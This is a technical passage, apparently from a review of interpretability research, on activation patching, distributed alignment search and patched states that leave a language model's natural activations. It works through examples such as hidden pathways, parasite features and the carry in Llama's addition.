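Suppose a layer has two units and its natural states fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source state is at (r, 0) and the base state is at (0, r), both on the edge. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives the patched state (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% more than that of the furthest natural state.

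For a source (u₁, u₂) and a base (v₁, v₂), the patched state is (u₁, v₂), which falls outside the disc if u₁² + v₂² > r². If the base and source are equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, about 9.5% of patched states fall outside it.

If natural states fill a high-dimensional ball of radius r, a patched state that combines k runs can lie up to r√k from the centre, because each run contributes a part no longer than r and the parts are at right angles to each other. For a base and two sources, this limit is about 1.73r. Rotating the coordinates, as DAS does, does not change the limit, because rotating a ball leaves it unchanged.

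### When mixing never leaves the natural states

Grant and colleagues prove exactly which sets of states avoid this problem. Let M be the set of natural states, and let Iⱼ be the set of values that coordinate j takes in M. Copying any choice of coordinates between any two states in M always gives another state in M if and only if

M = I₁ × … × I_d.

Mixing never leaves the set M of natural states exactly when M contains every combination of separately reachable values. If M contains them all, a swap can't produce a state outside it. For the converse, suppose mixing never leaves M, and let t₁, …, t_d be any separately reachable values. Start with a natural state whose first coordinate is t₁, copy in t₂ from a natural state that has it, then t₃, and so on. The state stays natural after each step, and the last step produces the full combination. The proof also works if each coordinate is a whole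 subspace, as in DAS.

The exclusive-or network fails this condition because one of the four pairs of A and O is missing, but the rotated coordinates of the network that computes "p and q" meet it.

If M is also convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), each Iⱼ is an interval and M is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues write in their main text that all other shapes lead to divergence, but their proof covers only convex shapes. The four corners of an axis-aligned square, for example, are closed under swaps but do not form a box. A tilted box is not closed under swaps, but it becomes closed if it is rotated to line up with the axes. No rotation can make a disc closed, because it remains a disc.

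### Distances for three methods

To measure divergence in real models, Grant and colleagues used the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). It treats two sets of states as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other, where moving a share of the earth costs that share times the distance it travels:

EMD = min Σ γᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − ĥⱼ‖,

where hᵢ is a natural state, ĥⱼ is a patched state, γᵢⱼ is the share moved between them, and the minimum is over all ways to match the two piles.

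The exclusive-or network is small enough to calculate this by hand. If all four inputs are equally likely, the 16 possible swaps of A change the shares as follows:

| State (A, O) | Ordinary runs | After swaps of A |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| (0, 1) | 8/16 | 9/16 |
| (1, 1) | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/16 |

The repair with the least total movement shifts 1/16 of the probability from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and 1/16 from (0, 1) to (1, 1), each over a distance of 1, so the EMD is 0.125. Only half of this comes from the impossible state (1, 0), and the rest comes from the ordinary state (0, 1) becoming more common.

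A baseline is therefore necessary. For each patched state, Grant and colleagues found a natural state with the values that the intervention was meant to produce. They measured the EMD between these matched states and the original natural ones. Differences in how often values occur affect this baseline too, so a higher EMD for the patched states indicates that the patched states themselves are unusual.

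They examined three methods:

| Method | How it creates a state | Where they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Adds the difference between two average activations | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 |
| Boundless DAS | Copies learned coordinates from a source | Alpaca, on the price-tagging task |

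The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods. Only Boundless DAS copies values from source runs; the other two can create values that are not even separately reachable. The researchers stress that the result shows only that divergence is common, and does not invalidate the methods or the claims based on them.

### Divergence that does no harm

Some divergence doesn't affect the output because the later layers don't use the directions in which it occurs. The output can also stay the same when a patch moves a state along directions they do use, but not far enough to cross a decision boundary. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate b, which tends to be larger when another coordinate, a, is larger. Two natural states are (a, b) = (5, 3) and (1, 1). Copying b from the second into the first gives (5, 1), which no input produces. The output is the same as for (5,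 3) because b is still positive. This would happen in a network that stored how far a price exceeds a limit but used only whether it does.

Grant and colleagues consider this harmless to the claim that b is one of the directions the later layers use, though it would not be harmless to a claim about how a and b normally vary together. They argue that no list of harmless divergences can be complete, because anyone can extend it by making the claim more permissive.

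### A unit that only a patch activates

A *hidden pathway* is a unit, direction or larger part of a network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a layer of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, that feeds three ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds the three units and chooses class A if the sum is positive, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B state:

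| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, as intended. But in case 1 the change depends entirely on u₃, which is 0 in every natural state. In case 2 it depends on u₁, which also identifies one of the natural class A states.

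Grant and colleagues then move the patched state to the nearest mixture of the two class A states. The answer returns to B, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. But the nearest mixture is the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is not itself in class A because all three units are 0 there. The same correction reverses the patch in case 2, which worked through an ordinary unit, so the correction does not distinguish the two mechanisms.

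Mean-difference patching is not an interchange intervention, and no input produces the value h₄ = −0.5. But values that inputs do produce can also activate u₃. Copying h₁ = 1 from case 1 of class A into case 2 gives the state (1, 1, 1, 0), in which u₃ is 1. Each of the four values is reachable separately. The answer is still A, so a test that checks only the answer would not detect the new activity.

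In another of their examples, two signals cancel, as in the dispute about GPT-2. The output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ equals h₂ on every input. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying h₂ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1, the source's output. Yet h₃ and h₄, which determine the output in ordinary runs, have not changed. Grant and colleagues think that exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

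### Changes that appear only in another context

A patch can also have an effect that the chosen tests never reveal. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioral change*. They extend the ReLU circuit with a number v, which stands for information from the context, and with a third class, C. The three classes receive the scores

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃,

B: 0.25,

C: u₃ + v − 1.

The network outputs the answer with the highest score, and ties go to the earlier letter. After the patch in case 1, u₃ is 0.5 and the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and v − 0.5, so the network outputs A if v is at most 0.75 and C if v is higher. In ordinary runs u₃ is 0, and the network outputs C only if v exceeds 1.25.

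If an experimenter tests the patch only in contexts where v is below 0.75, it will work every time. In contexts where v lies between 0.75 and 1.25, the same patch leads to an answer that no class A or class B input would produce. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible for a language model. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report any divergence that affects what the later layers compute, and repeat their interventions in varied contexts.

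### Pulling patched states towards natural ones

Divergence also depends on which coordinates the experimenter copies, so a search for coordinates can try to keep it small. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced a training objective suited to this, which uses natural states as examples of what a successful intervention should produce. The objective was originally designed for comparing two networks when an experimenter cannot intervene on one of them, as is often the case with a brain.

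Suppose an intervention should leave one variable with the value u and another with the value w. The experimenter collects m natural states from inputs that have both values and averages them:

h_CL = (1/m) Σ h(xᵢ).

This average is the *counterfactual latent*, or CL, vector. The CL loss measures how far the patched state ĥ is from it, in both distance and direction:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

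Training minimises L_DAS + ε·L_CL, where L_DAS is the usual penalty for a wrong output and ε sets the weight of the new term, L_CL. This loss leads the search to an alignment map whose swaps produce more typical states, rather than correcting the patched states after each swap.

When Grant and colleagues added this loss to Boundless DAS on the price-tagging task, small values of ε reduced the EMD without lowering the IIA. So some of the rotations that gave the right outputs produced patched states closer to natural ones than others did.

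A second experiment used a simulated layer with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. The meaningful coordinates clustered around ten points, with −1 or 1 on one axis and 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 on the other, and a small network learned to tell the ten clusters apart. Within each cluster the two coordinates varied together, so copying one without the other could create an unusual state. The researchers modified the CL loss to cover only the coordinates assigned to variables, and trained one alignment map with this loss alone, ignoring the network's outputs:

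| What the search minimised | EMD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs, as in ordinary DAS | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Distance from CL vectors | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The distance fell by 78%, while the IIA was already almost perfect. To find out whether this has practical value, the researchers divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one. They trained a network and an alignment map on each group and tested the map on the other group. Maps trained with the CL loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, the relation between distance in training and IIA on the other group was approximately

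IIA = 0.99 − 0.34 · EMD,

with an R² of 0.73, which means that distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA.

The effect is small in absolute terms. On this line, a reduction from 0.032 to 0.007 would raise the IIA by less than one percentage point. The 30 runs also included three types of training objective, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the relation. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the modified loss only in simple settings, that it reduces harmless as well as harmful divergence, and that a smaller distance does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. They also have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful.

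### Combinations with no natural example

The CL loss requires natural states with the intended combination of values. In the equality task, the experimenter can always find them. No natural states exist for a French city in Asia, or for an amount that is both too low and too high, so there is nothing to average into a target for the loss.

The price-tagging experiment had a milder version of this problem. Because prices vary almost continuously, the existing dataset contained few suitable examples, so Grant and colleagues generated a new prompt for each intervention. Generating prompts solves the problem only when a combination is missing from the dataset but possible in the task.

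If the algorithm stores only whether the amount reaches the lower limit, the target has to match only that variable, so any prompt whose amount is too low will do. But when the base amount is above its upper limit, the patched run is supposed to keep that information. The loss would then pull the patched state towards a natural state in which the amount is too low and not also above the upper limit. Grant and colleagues do not discuss these cases.

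The modified loss can use a separate target for each variable. Each target needs natural examples of only one value, so targets are available for any values that are separately reachable. However, each part of the loss then covers only one variable's subspace, so the loss doesn't penalise unnatural combinations of values across subspaces.

An average can also be a poor target when natural examples do exist. In the ReLU circuit, the average of the two class A states produces the answer B. If the natural states form a ring, their average is in the middle, where there may be no natural states.

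### Following a curve of natural states

Several researchers have tried to follow such shapes instead of averaging across them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which lay in order around a loop.

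Linear steering moves an activation in a straight line from one average to another, whereas *manifold steering* moves it along the fitted curve. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius r, the halfway point of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22r from the centre, far from the point for any day. In the experiments, the model's predictions along straight lines tended to jump between days that are not neighbours. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday.

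To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far the outputs strayed from it along each path. Lower numbers are more natural:

| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, manifold steering was better by a factor of 2.8. The researchers also worked backward, searching for activations that would move the outputs along their natural curve. The resulting path followed the curve of natural activations more closely than a straight line did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with straight-line steering pushing a model's predictions away from the intended distribution.

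In a further experiment with two variables, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk through the grid. The model's activations formed a curved surface on which position corresponded to row and column. Steering along one direction of the surface changed the column and left the row almost unchanged.

The closure theorem explains why this can work. Every row occurs with every column, so swapping the surface's own coordinates always gives another point on the surface. Because the surface is curved, swapping straight coordinates of the layer could give a point off it. Curved coordinates can therefore remove divergence caused by the shape of the natural states, but they could not make a combination of row and column natural if it never occurred.

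Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting coordinates to natural activations would also help exclude the arbitrary alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues constructed. In their experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues steer the answer itself and leave controlling intermediate variables to future work. They also knew in advance how the days, letters and grid squares were arranged. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a way to learn the shape from activations without labels for that arrangement.

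### Why a short distance is not enough

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automatically flags patched activations that lie more than 2 standard units from ordinary ones, based on the mean and covariance of the ordinary activations. It then labels the divergence "pernicious" if the patch has at least 10% of the full effect, and "harmless" otherwise.

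Both thresholds are questionable. A typical sample from a 768-dimensional normal distribution is about √768 ≈ 28 units from the mean by this measure, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every ordinary activation. The second rule depends only on the size of the effect, so a patch that works through the model's usual mechanism would get the same label as one that uses a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can separate those two cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit activated only when its input exceeded the highest value that input had reached on any of their prompts, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. They could then switch the added units off to determine which successful interventions depended on them.

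Liu and Chen scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success through a hidden pathway above a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through hidden pathways were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. They suggest that a small change was enough to trigger an added pathway, while the model's own mechanism often required a larger change.

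They had more success with the layers after the patch. Their method records the range of each neuron in these layers during ordinary runs that end in the same answer. It then forces every neuron back into its recorded range during the patched run and measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears. When the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00.

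In another version, the hidden pathway acted through 128 neurons while keeping each one within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual. In the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70, because a check on one neuron at a time can't detect values that are reachable separately but not jointly. Comparing whole layers with nearby natural states raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these tests, but it remained at 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

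When the added pathways pushed neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen then added a penalty for unusual activity in the later layers. This reduced that share from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty redirected DAS only when it could use the directions that carried the genuine signal. When Liu and Chen also blocked those directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on hidden pathways.

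The hidden pathways were added to these models artificially, so the experiment does not show how often such pathways occur in practice. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. In the models with added pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of the cases that involved out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations. The low rate in unmodified models therefore suggests that few successes depend heavily on individual out-of-range neurons, but it provides very little evidence about dependence on unusual combinations.

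### Stating which interventions a score covers

A score can also change when the experimenter copies a larger share of units from another run. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simpler version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, he copied some of the kept units from a run on a second image, choosing each unit independently with probability p, and made the same swap in both networks. The best simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests at p = 0.1, but in only 68.9% at p = 0.5.

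Asiaee recommends that researchers state which inputs and interventions a score averages over, and report an interval that remains valid even if they check the results repeatedly and stop once the results look convincing. Such an interval shows how precisely the experiment has measured agreement under the stated interventions, but not whether those interventions were the right ones for the claim. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions that connect their experiments to causal claims, and audits ten interpretability papers, including the Alpaca study and the critique of subspace patching.

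For mixed states, it would be useful to report separate scores for combinations that some allowed input produces and combinations that no allowed input produces. For the exclusive-or network with the readout |O − A|, the single IIA of 93.75% against "O and not A" would become 100% for the natural combinations and 0% for the impossible one.

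## The carry in two-digit addition: whether staying near natural states is enough

To report separate scores for possible and impossible combinations, an investigator needs to know which combinations occur. For two-digit addition this is easy to work out, and only one combination is impossible. But an intervention can succeed on the combinations that occur even if the investigator hasn't found a variable that the model uses.

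### One missing combination out of 20

Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark includes addition of numbers with up to two digits. Their high-level model is the method that children learn at school. It adds the ones digits, keeps the last digit of the sum, and sets the *carry* to 1 if the sum is 10 or more and to 0 otherwise. It then adds the tens digits and the carry. In their example, the base 17 + 25 has a carry of 1 and the source 30 + 47 has a carry of 0, so copying the source's carry into the base changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32.

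The ones digit of the answer has ten possible values and the carry has two, which makes 20 pairs. The answer ends in d without a carry if the ones digits of the two numbers add up to d, and with a carry if they add up to 10 + d. Two digits add up to at most 18, so an answer ending in 9 never comes with a carry. The other 19 pairs are jointly reachable.

An interchange can still require the missing pair, a carry of 1 with a ones digit of 9. For example, the source 27 + 64 has a carry of 1, and the base 24 + 35 = 59 ends in 9. Copying the carry from source to base should turn 59 into 69. If all digits are equally likely, 10% of bases have ones digits that add up to 9 and 45% of sources have a carry, so 4.5% of ordered base-source combinations require the missing pair. These are one in 11 of the swaps that change the carry.

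The number 69 is also the answer to an ordinary prompt, such as 34 + 35. The swap can lead to a number that no prompt produces only if both tens digits are 9. For example, 95 + 94 = 189 would become 199, but the largest sum of two two-digit numbers is 198.

Every swap that changes the carry contradicts the base's digits. If 27 + 64 receives a carry of 0, the answer becomes 81 instead of 91. A ones digit of 1 can occur without a carry, as in 60 + 21, but the base's ones digits are still 7 and 4, which always produce a carry. The same problem arises outside addition, because any intervention that changes a variable contradicts the inputs that normally determine it.

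The contradiction affects reachability if the patched layer still stores the ones digits or their sum. The sum has 19 possible values, and each determines the carry, so only 19 of the 38 pairs of sum and carry can occur. In that case, every swap that changes the carry produces an impossible pair. Random swaps produce an impossible state 4.5% or 49.5% of the time, depending on what else the layer stores.

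### A variable that rotations could not find

DAS had little success with the carry. In Llama 3.1 8B, its IIA was 65% in the best layer and 54% on average, while copying the whole vector reached 45% in its best layer. Half of the tests used random sources and half used sources chosen to change the carry, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the model may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form.

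In a later competition on the same benchmark, one team made DAS more flexible by adding a non-linear step (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). This raised the best score for a city's country in Llama from 64% to 79%, but the score for the carry stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that researchers need more controls to show that a method has isolated a concept in the model.

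### Reading one direction and writing another

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe how even a linear map can appear to find a variable that the model does not use. With any invertible linear map, copying one coordinate from a source gives the patched state

ĥ = h(b) + (r·h(s) − r·h(b)) w, where r·w = 1.

The intervention reads along the direction r and writes along the direction w. These are the same for a rotation but can differ for other linear maps. A *parasite feature* arises when the intervention reads along a direction that separates two groups of inputs and uses the difference to push the state along an unrelated direction that changes the output.

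To illustrate this, they invented a false grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. The rule requires "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". A model that has learned English has no basis for connecting the subject's gender with the verb's number.

Suppose a layer stores gender as G, which is about −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine subjects, and number as N, which is −2 for every singular subject. The later layers choose a singular verb if N is below −1 and a plural verb if N is above 1. They never use G to choose the verb. Now let the map read G and write along (1, 2), so that each unit of difference in G also moves N by 2:

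| Base (G, N) | Source (G, N) | Patched state | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man (−1, −2) | A woman (1, −2) | (1, 2) | plural |
| A woman (1, −2) | A man (−1, −2) | (−1, −6) | singular |
| A man (−1, −2) | Another man (−1.1, −2) | (−1.1, −2.2) | singular |

After each swap, the verb follows the source's gender as the false rule requires, although nothing in the model connects gender to the verb. A rotation that combined G and N could move N by at most half the difference in G. N would then rise only from −2 to −1, too little for a plural verb.

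### When such a map must exist

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

1. One direction steers the output. Past a threshold on one side, the model gives the answer that the algorithm gives when its variable is 1. Past the opposite threshold, it gives the answer for 0.
2. Another direction separates the inputs for which the variable is 1 from those for which it is 0.
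3. The two groups are compact enough, compared with the distance between them, for one amplification factor to work for every swap.

The third condition is easiest to state when the directions are at right angles. Let D be a distance that always separates the two groups, and W the largest spread within a group. Let C be the distance along the steering direction that is enough to take any state past the required threshold, and M the smallest distance between any state and a threshold. The amplification factor λ must satisfy

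C/D < λ < M/W.

The lower limit ensures that a swap between groups crosses the threshold, and the upper limit ensures that a swap within a group does not. In the grammar example, C = 3, D = 2, M = 1 and W = 0.1, so any factor between 1.5 and 10 works, including the factor of 2 used in the map above.

The proof also requires the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, because a swap between identical inputs changes nothing. The false grammar rule doesn't meet this requirement because the model already predicts "is" after "The woman next to the counter". In the experiments, the researchers therefore trained the map to keep the verb unchanged when base and source had the same gender.

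They prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify the difference, so half the distance between the two groups must exceed C. Restricting DAS to rotations makes parasite features harder to find but does not exclude them.

### Testing the false rule in language models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation vector, then applies an invertible linear transformation to only the first two coordinates. The intervention copies only the first coordinate.

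They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others, patching at the last token of the subject. In Pythia-1B, the map made the verb follow the subject's gender, most strongly in layer 4. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, patching with the map multiplied the odds of the verb required by the false rule by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the map and the rotation both multiplied the odds by about 12. So a rotation can also connect unrelated features in practice.

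Another test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." The model had to say whether the sentiment was positive or negative, which depends on the adjectives. The researchers trained a map to make the model's answer depend instead on whether the noun concerned entertainment or food. On words that did not appear in training, swapping the noun's category multiplied the probability of the required answer relative to the other by about 37.

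### The carry in Llama 3.1

A researcher might reasonably expect to find the carry, unlike the grammar rule. Sutter and colleagues trained their map on 34,400 pairs of addition problems, patching at the last token of the prompt, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. It changed the answer as the algorithm predicts across a range of layers, working best in layer 20, and did better than rotations.

To find out what the map had learned, they moved test prompts to points throughout the plane formed by its two special coordinates at this layer and recorded how the answer changed. Ordinary prompts with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal, both in a region where the answer stayed the same. Along the other diagonal, the answer rose by 10 on one side and fell by 10 on the other. The direction that separates prompts with a carry from those without was therefore at right angles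 to the direction that changes the answer.

For comparison, the same plot for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B showed singular subjects in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction that separates singular from plural subjects could also steer the verb.

They then trained nine new maps for Llama, one for each number from 1 to 9, so that a change in the carry would add or subtract that number instead of 10. Every map succeeded in at least 96.6% of tests. A carry from the ones column is worth exactly 10, so the maps that made it worth 3 or 7 cannot have found a carry that the model uses for addition. Since those maps succeeded anyway, the success of the map for 10 is also weak evidence that it found such a carry.

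An ablation gave further evidence. The researchers removed both special coordinates at layer 20 and let the model continue:

| What they removed at layer 20 | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two learned dimensions | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions, average of 10 trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If Llama needed the carry signal in this subspace, accuracy should have fallen substantially. The researchers caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop does not prove the model never uses them. The drop is also about two and a half times the variation across the random trials, so the two dimensions may play a small role.

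Sutter and colleagues do not conclude that Llama has no carry. The map may have found a parasite feature even if the model stores a real carry elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

### How Llama adds

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, another paper from 2026, suggests that layer 20 is too late to look for a carry. It locates the main addition step in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. After this step, patching the subspace for the sum gave an IIA of 100%. A carry in layer 20 could therefore be left over from an earlier calculation. Removing it would then do no harm, even if Llama had needed it before.

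The addition step may not need a carry. Llama represents a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the period-10 circle, the numbers 1, 11 and 91 share a position, so it gives the last digit. The period-100 circle distinguishes all the numbers from 0 to 99. To add 27 and 64, a network can add their angles on each circle. The period-10 result passes a full turn and ends at 1, while the period-100 result ends at 91. The network does not have to record that the period-10 angle completed a turn.

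*Arithmetic in the Wild* attributes most of this calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP at that layer. Removing them reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. Most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers, so the 28 probably do not include every neuron that helps with the longer periods. The experiments reduce the need to posit a separate carry, but they do not rule one out.

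Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a similar division between layers for three-digit sums in the older Llama 3 8B. Copying the last token's vector from another problem always transferred that problem's answer at layer 17 or later, and never did at earlier layers. The answer also seems to become available at a consistent depth however the problem is phrased. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that linear probes can read it from a consistent layer of Llama-3-8B in equations, Python code and word problems.

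In these later layers, Yan could edit individual digits of the answer, for example changing 423 to 453. The direction for a tens digit depended on the hundreds digit. Directions from one context usually failed in another, but worked after a rotation fitted to the new context. Random rotations and rotations fitted to the wrong context did not help, as controls should not, whereas the carry map worked for every number the researchers tried.

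An edit in a late layer can therefore change an answer by 10 without changing a carry. But Yan's edits needed different directions in different contexts, so the experiments do not explain how one direction in Llama 3.1 can add 10 to many sums.

Other models may well use a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. In its final layer, activations for the same output digit separated according to the carry from the columns to the right. Qwen produces long answers one digit at a time, so it needs to take those columns into account before it writes their digits. Llama, by contrast, produces a two-digit answer as a single token.

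Wen and colleagues found that the activations also varied smoothly with what they call the carry potential,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For a potential of 1.51, for instance, the carry is 1. The model's errors tended to occur when Φ was close to a whole number, where a small disturbance could change the carry. These results show that the activations contain information about the carry, but mostly come from probes and plots rather than interventions on the carry itself.

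A stored carry potential, Φ, would change the number of possible combinations. In two-digit addition, Φ is one tenth of the sum of the ones digits, so it has 19 possible values, and each value determines the ones digit of the answer. Only 19 of the 190 pairs of Φ and ones digit occur, and 90% of random swaps would produce an impossible pair.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit carry in a small transformer trained to multiply. The paper suggests that large pretrained models often lack one because their training data never required them to develop a systematic method.

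### Whether joint reachability would exclude parasite features

Unlike the dormant route through GPT-2's MLP, a parasite feature can use a direction that is active in ordinary runs. Sutter and colleagues point out that the patched state may therefore land "somewhere the model visits naturally, just not from these inputs". They regard parasite features as a form of harmful divergence in which the patched state may still be close to natural states. They do not report how far the patched states in Llama were from natural ones.

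The grammar example shows how this can happen. Patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man gives G = 1 and N = 2, which represents a feminine plural subject. No prompt in the task produces this state, because all the subjects are singular. If the allowed inputs include "The women next to the counter", the state becomes reachable. The patched run then produces a plural verb for the same reason as an ordinary run about several women, but this does not make gender the cause of the verb's number.

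In the carry experiment, joint reachability gives different results for the algorithm and for the activations. The algorithm's ones digit and carry form a possible pair in all but 4.5% of random swaps, so excluding the impossible pair would leave nearly all of the misleading successes. But no ordinary addition prompt lay in the regions of the learned plane where the answer changed. A rule requiring the two learned coordinates to be jointly reachable on addition prompts would therefore have rejected the patches that changed the answer. If the rule allowed any prompt as input, it might accept them.

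Even full reachability on the task's own inputs is not always enough. Consider again the network whose output copies X₃ while X₄ has no effect, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the only allowed inputs. Use the coordinates

Y₁ = X₄ and Y₂ = X₃ − X₄.

Y₂ is 0 on both inputs. Copying Y₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives Y₁ = 1 and Y₂ = 0, which translates back to X₃ = 1 and X₄ = 1. This is the state that (1, 1) produces, and the output changes to 1. All four base-source pairs give the output that the hypothesis "the output copies X₄" predicts, so the IIA is 100%, and every patched state is fully reachable. The hypothesis is still false, because only X₃ affects the output. The map reads X₄ but writes to X₃ as well, so the patch can change the output.

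Joint reachability is therefore not enough to support a claim about which variable a network uses, even if the alignment map is linear. It restricts which patched states are allowed, but the claim also depends on whether the signal that the intervention reads has the same effect when the network runs normally as the intervention produces.

### Checking the connection between signal and effect

An experimenter can look for inputs on which the two signals differ. In the network with X₃ and X₄, the input (0, 1) is enough. In the grammar task, plural subjects would show that the verb follows the subject's number regardless of its gender. For addition, 60 + 21 and 27 + 54 both equal 81, but only the second has a carry, so comparing them can help separate a carry signal from a signal for the answer.

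Another useful check is to copy more of the source, as Makelov and colleagues did in GPT-2. The plot for Llama implies that copying both special coordinates would leave the answer unchanged, because it would move the base to the source's place in the plane, where patches have no effect. A carry that the later layers used, however, should still transfer.

The false targets from 1 to 9 provide a control that other studies could adopt. An experimenter can train the same kind of map on the same amount of data to give the proposed variable an effect it could not have in the algorithm. If the map succeeds about as often with the false effect, its success with the predicted effect is little evidence about the algorithm.

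For the carry in Llama, the experimenter should also patch and ablate before the layer 18 MLP completes the sum, because a carry that the model uses to calculate the tens digit has to affect the answer before then. If removing a proposed carry at that stage caused errors of exactly 10, mainly on problems that require a carry, this would be evidence that the model uses the signal in ordinary addition. Unchanged accuracy would be harder to interpret, since the model might store the carry in more than one place.
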